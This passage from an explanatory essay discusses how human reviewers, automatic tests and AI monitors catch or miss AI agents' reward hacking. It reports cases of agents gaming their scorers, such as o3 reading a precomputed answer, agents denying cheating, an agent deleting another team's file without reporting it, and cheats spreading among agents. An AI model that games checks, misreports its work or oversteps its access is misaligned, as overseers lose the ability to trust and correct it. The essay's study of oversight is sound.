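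The graphics-chip program is a better illustration. The cheating code is only a few lines long and takes under a minute to read. But to see what is wrong with it, a reviewer has to know that the scorer has already calculated the answer and left it where the program can access it. METR's reviewers found cheating easy to recognise when the model described its strategy, as o3 did in that program's comments. Otherwise, recognising it could require familiarity with the task and careful study of the code. Reading faster would get a reviewer to the puzzling line sooner but wouldn't help them understand it.

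Attention can also run short when people leave the checking of AI output to others. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes research by Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. One complaint was that people now submit AI-written code that they could have read themselves but didn't, which leaves more work for reviewers.

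It's also hard to stay alert for something rare. Suppose a manager thoroughly checks 20 of an agent's runs, chosen at random, and never misses a cheat in a run they check. If the agent cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs, they are practically certain to find out. If it cheats in 0.8 per cent, the chance that the sample contains even one case is

1 − 0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.15.

As an agent improves, spot checks reveal less, and people are more tempted to stop checking. Stopping may be sensible for restaurant bookings, but not for work where one bad run in 125 could do serious damage.

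None of these surveys counted the errors that reviewers missed. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. The benchmark therefore includes tasks with planted loopholes, so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. An employer could test reviewers the same way, by showing them runs that contain known cheats, giving some reviewers more time and others a briefing from someone who knows the code, and comparing how many cheats each group catches.

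### Summaries, tests and AI reviewers

An agent can summarise its 100,000 words in 1,000, which take four minutes to read, but the reader then depends on what the agent includes. The agent that deleted the other team's file filed no report, and most of the models in AISI's tests denied cheating. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents on that list effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. People are therefore better off if someone else, or at least another model, writes the summary from the logs.

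Automatic tests can check an AI's work without anyone having to read it. They work well when they cover what the person cares about, but reward hacking exploits the cases where they don't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring. More tests can narrow that gap, but someone has to think of them, and people leave conditions out of tests for the same reasons they leave them out of requests.

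That leaves AI reviewers, which read quickly and don't get bored. In Kerner's survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations have AI agents review the code those agents wrote. This helps less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose 10 per cent of changes contain a serious fault. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the faults, 2 per cent of changes are approved with a serious fault. If it misses four-fifths because it makes the same mistakes as the author, the figure is 8 per cent, and the approval may make people less likely to check the code themselves.

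Developers in Newman and colleagues' study said AI review made their reviewing faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't. Perhaps the tools only catch small faults while the queue keeps growing. Or the most overworked teams may have adopted them first, in which case the tools could be helping even though the comparison doesn't show it.

METR's experience suggests how much a single check can miss. In one set of runs, it looked for cheating both by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having an AI monitor read the records, with people confirming each case. The two methods agreed on two cheats. The monitor found two more that the scores had missed, and the scores revealed one that the monitor had missed. So the scores caught three and the monitor four. If the methods miss cheats independently, the estimated total is

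3 × 4 / 2 = 6,

which is one more than the five they found between them. With so few cases this is only a rough guide, and cheats that are hard to spot by either method would make the true number higher. The monitor was also crude by METR's own account. AISI refined its monitor several times and still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did. Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat on a new problem with nothing to copy (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of other agents).

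Developers could use the reviewer's verdicts to train cheating out of the model. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the reviewer can't detect, and suggests fixing the loophole instead of punishing the model for using it. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people and monitors that read their written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these monitors work, most people will have to trust them without being able to check them.

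Often the quickest way to check an AI's work is to bypass its own account of it. The woman can ring the restaurant and ask what the menu costs and whether there are any stairs. That takes two minutes, however many pages of notes the agent wrote, because she knows what would ruin the evening and can ask someone who has no reason to please the agent. A company that has just received 100,000 words of software can't check it this way, because there is nobody it can ring for the answer.
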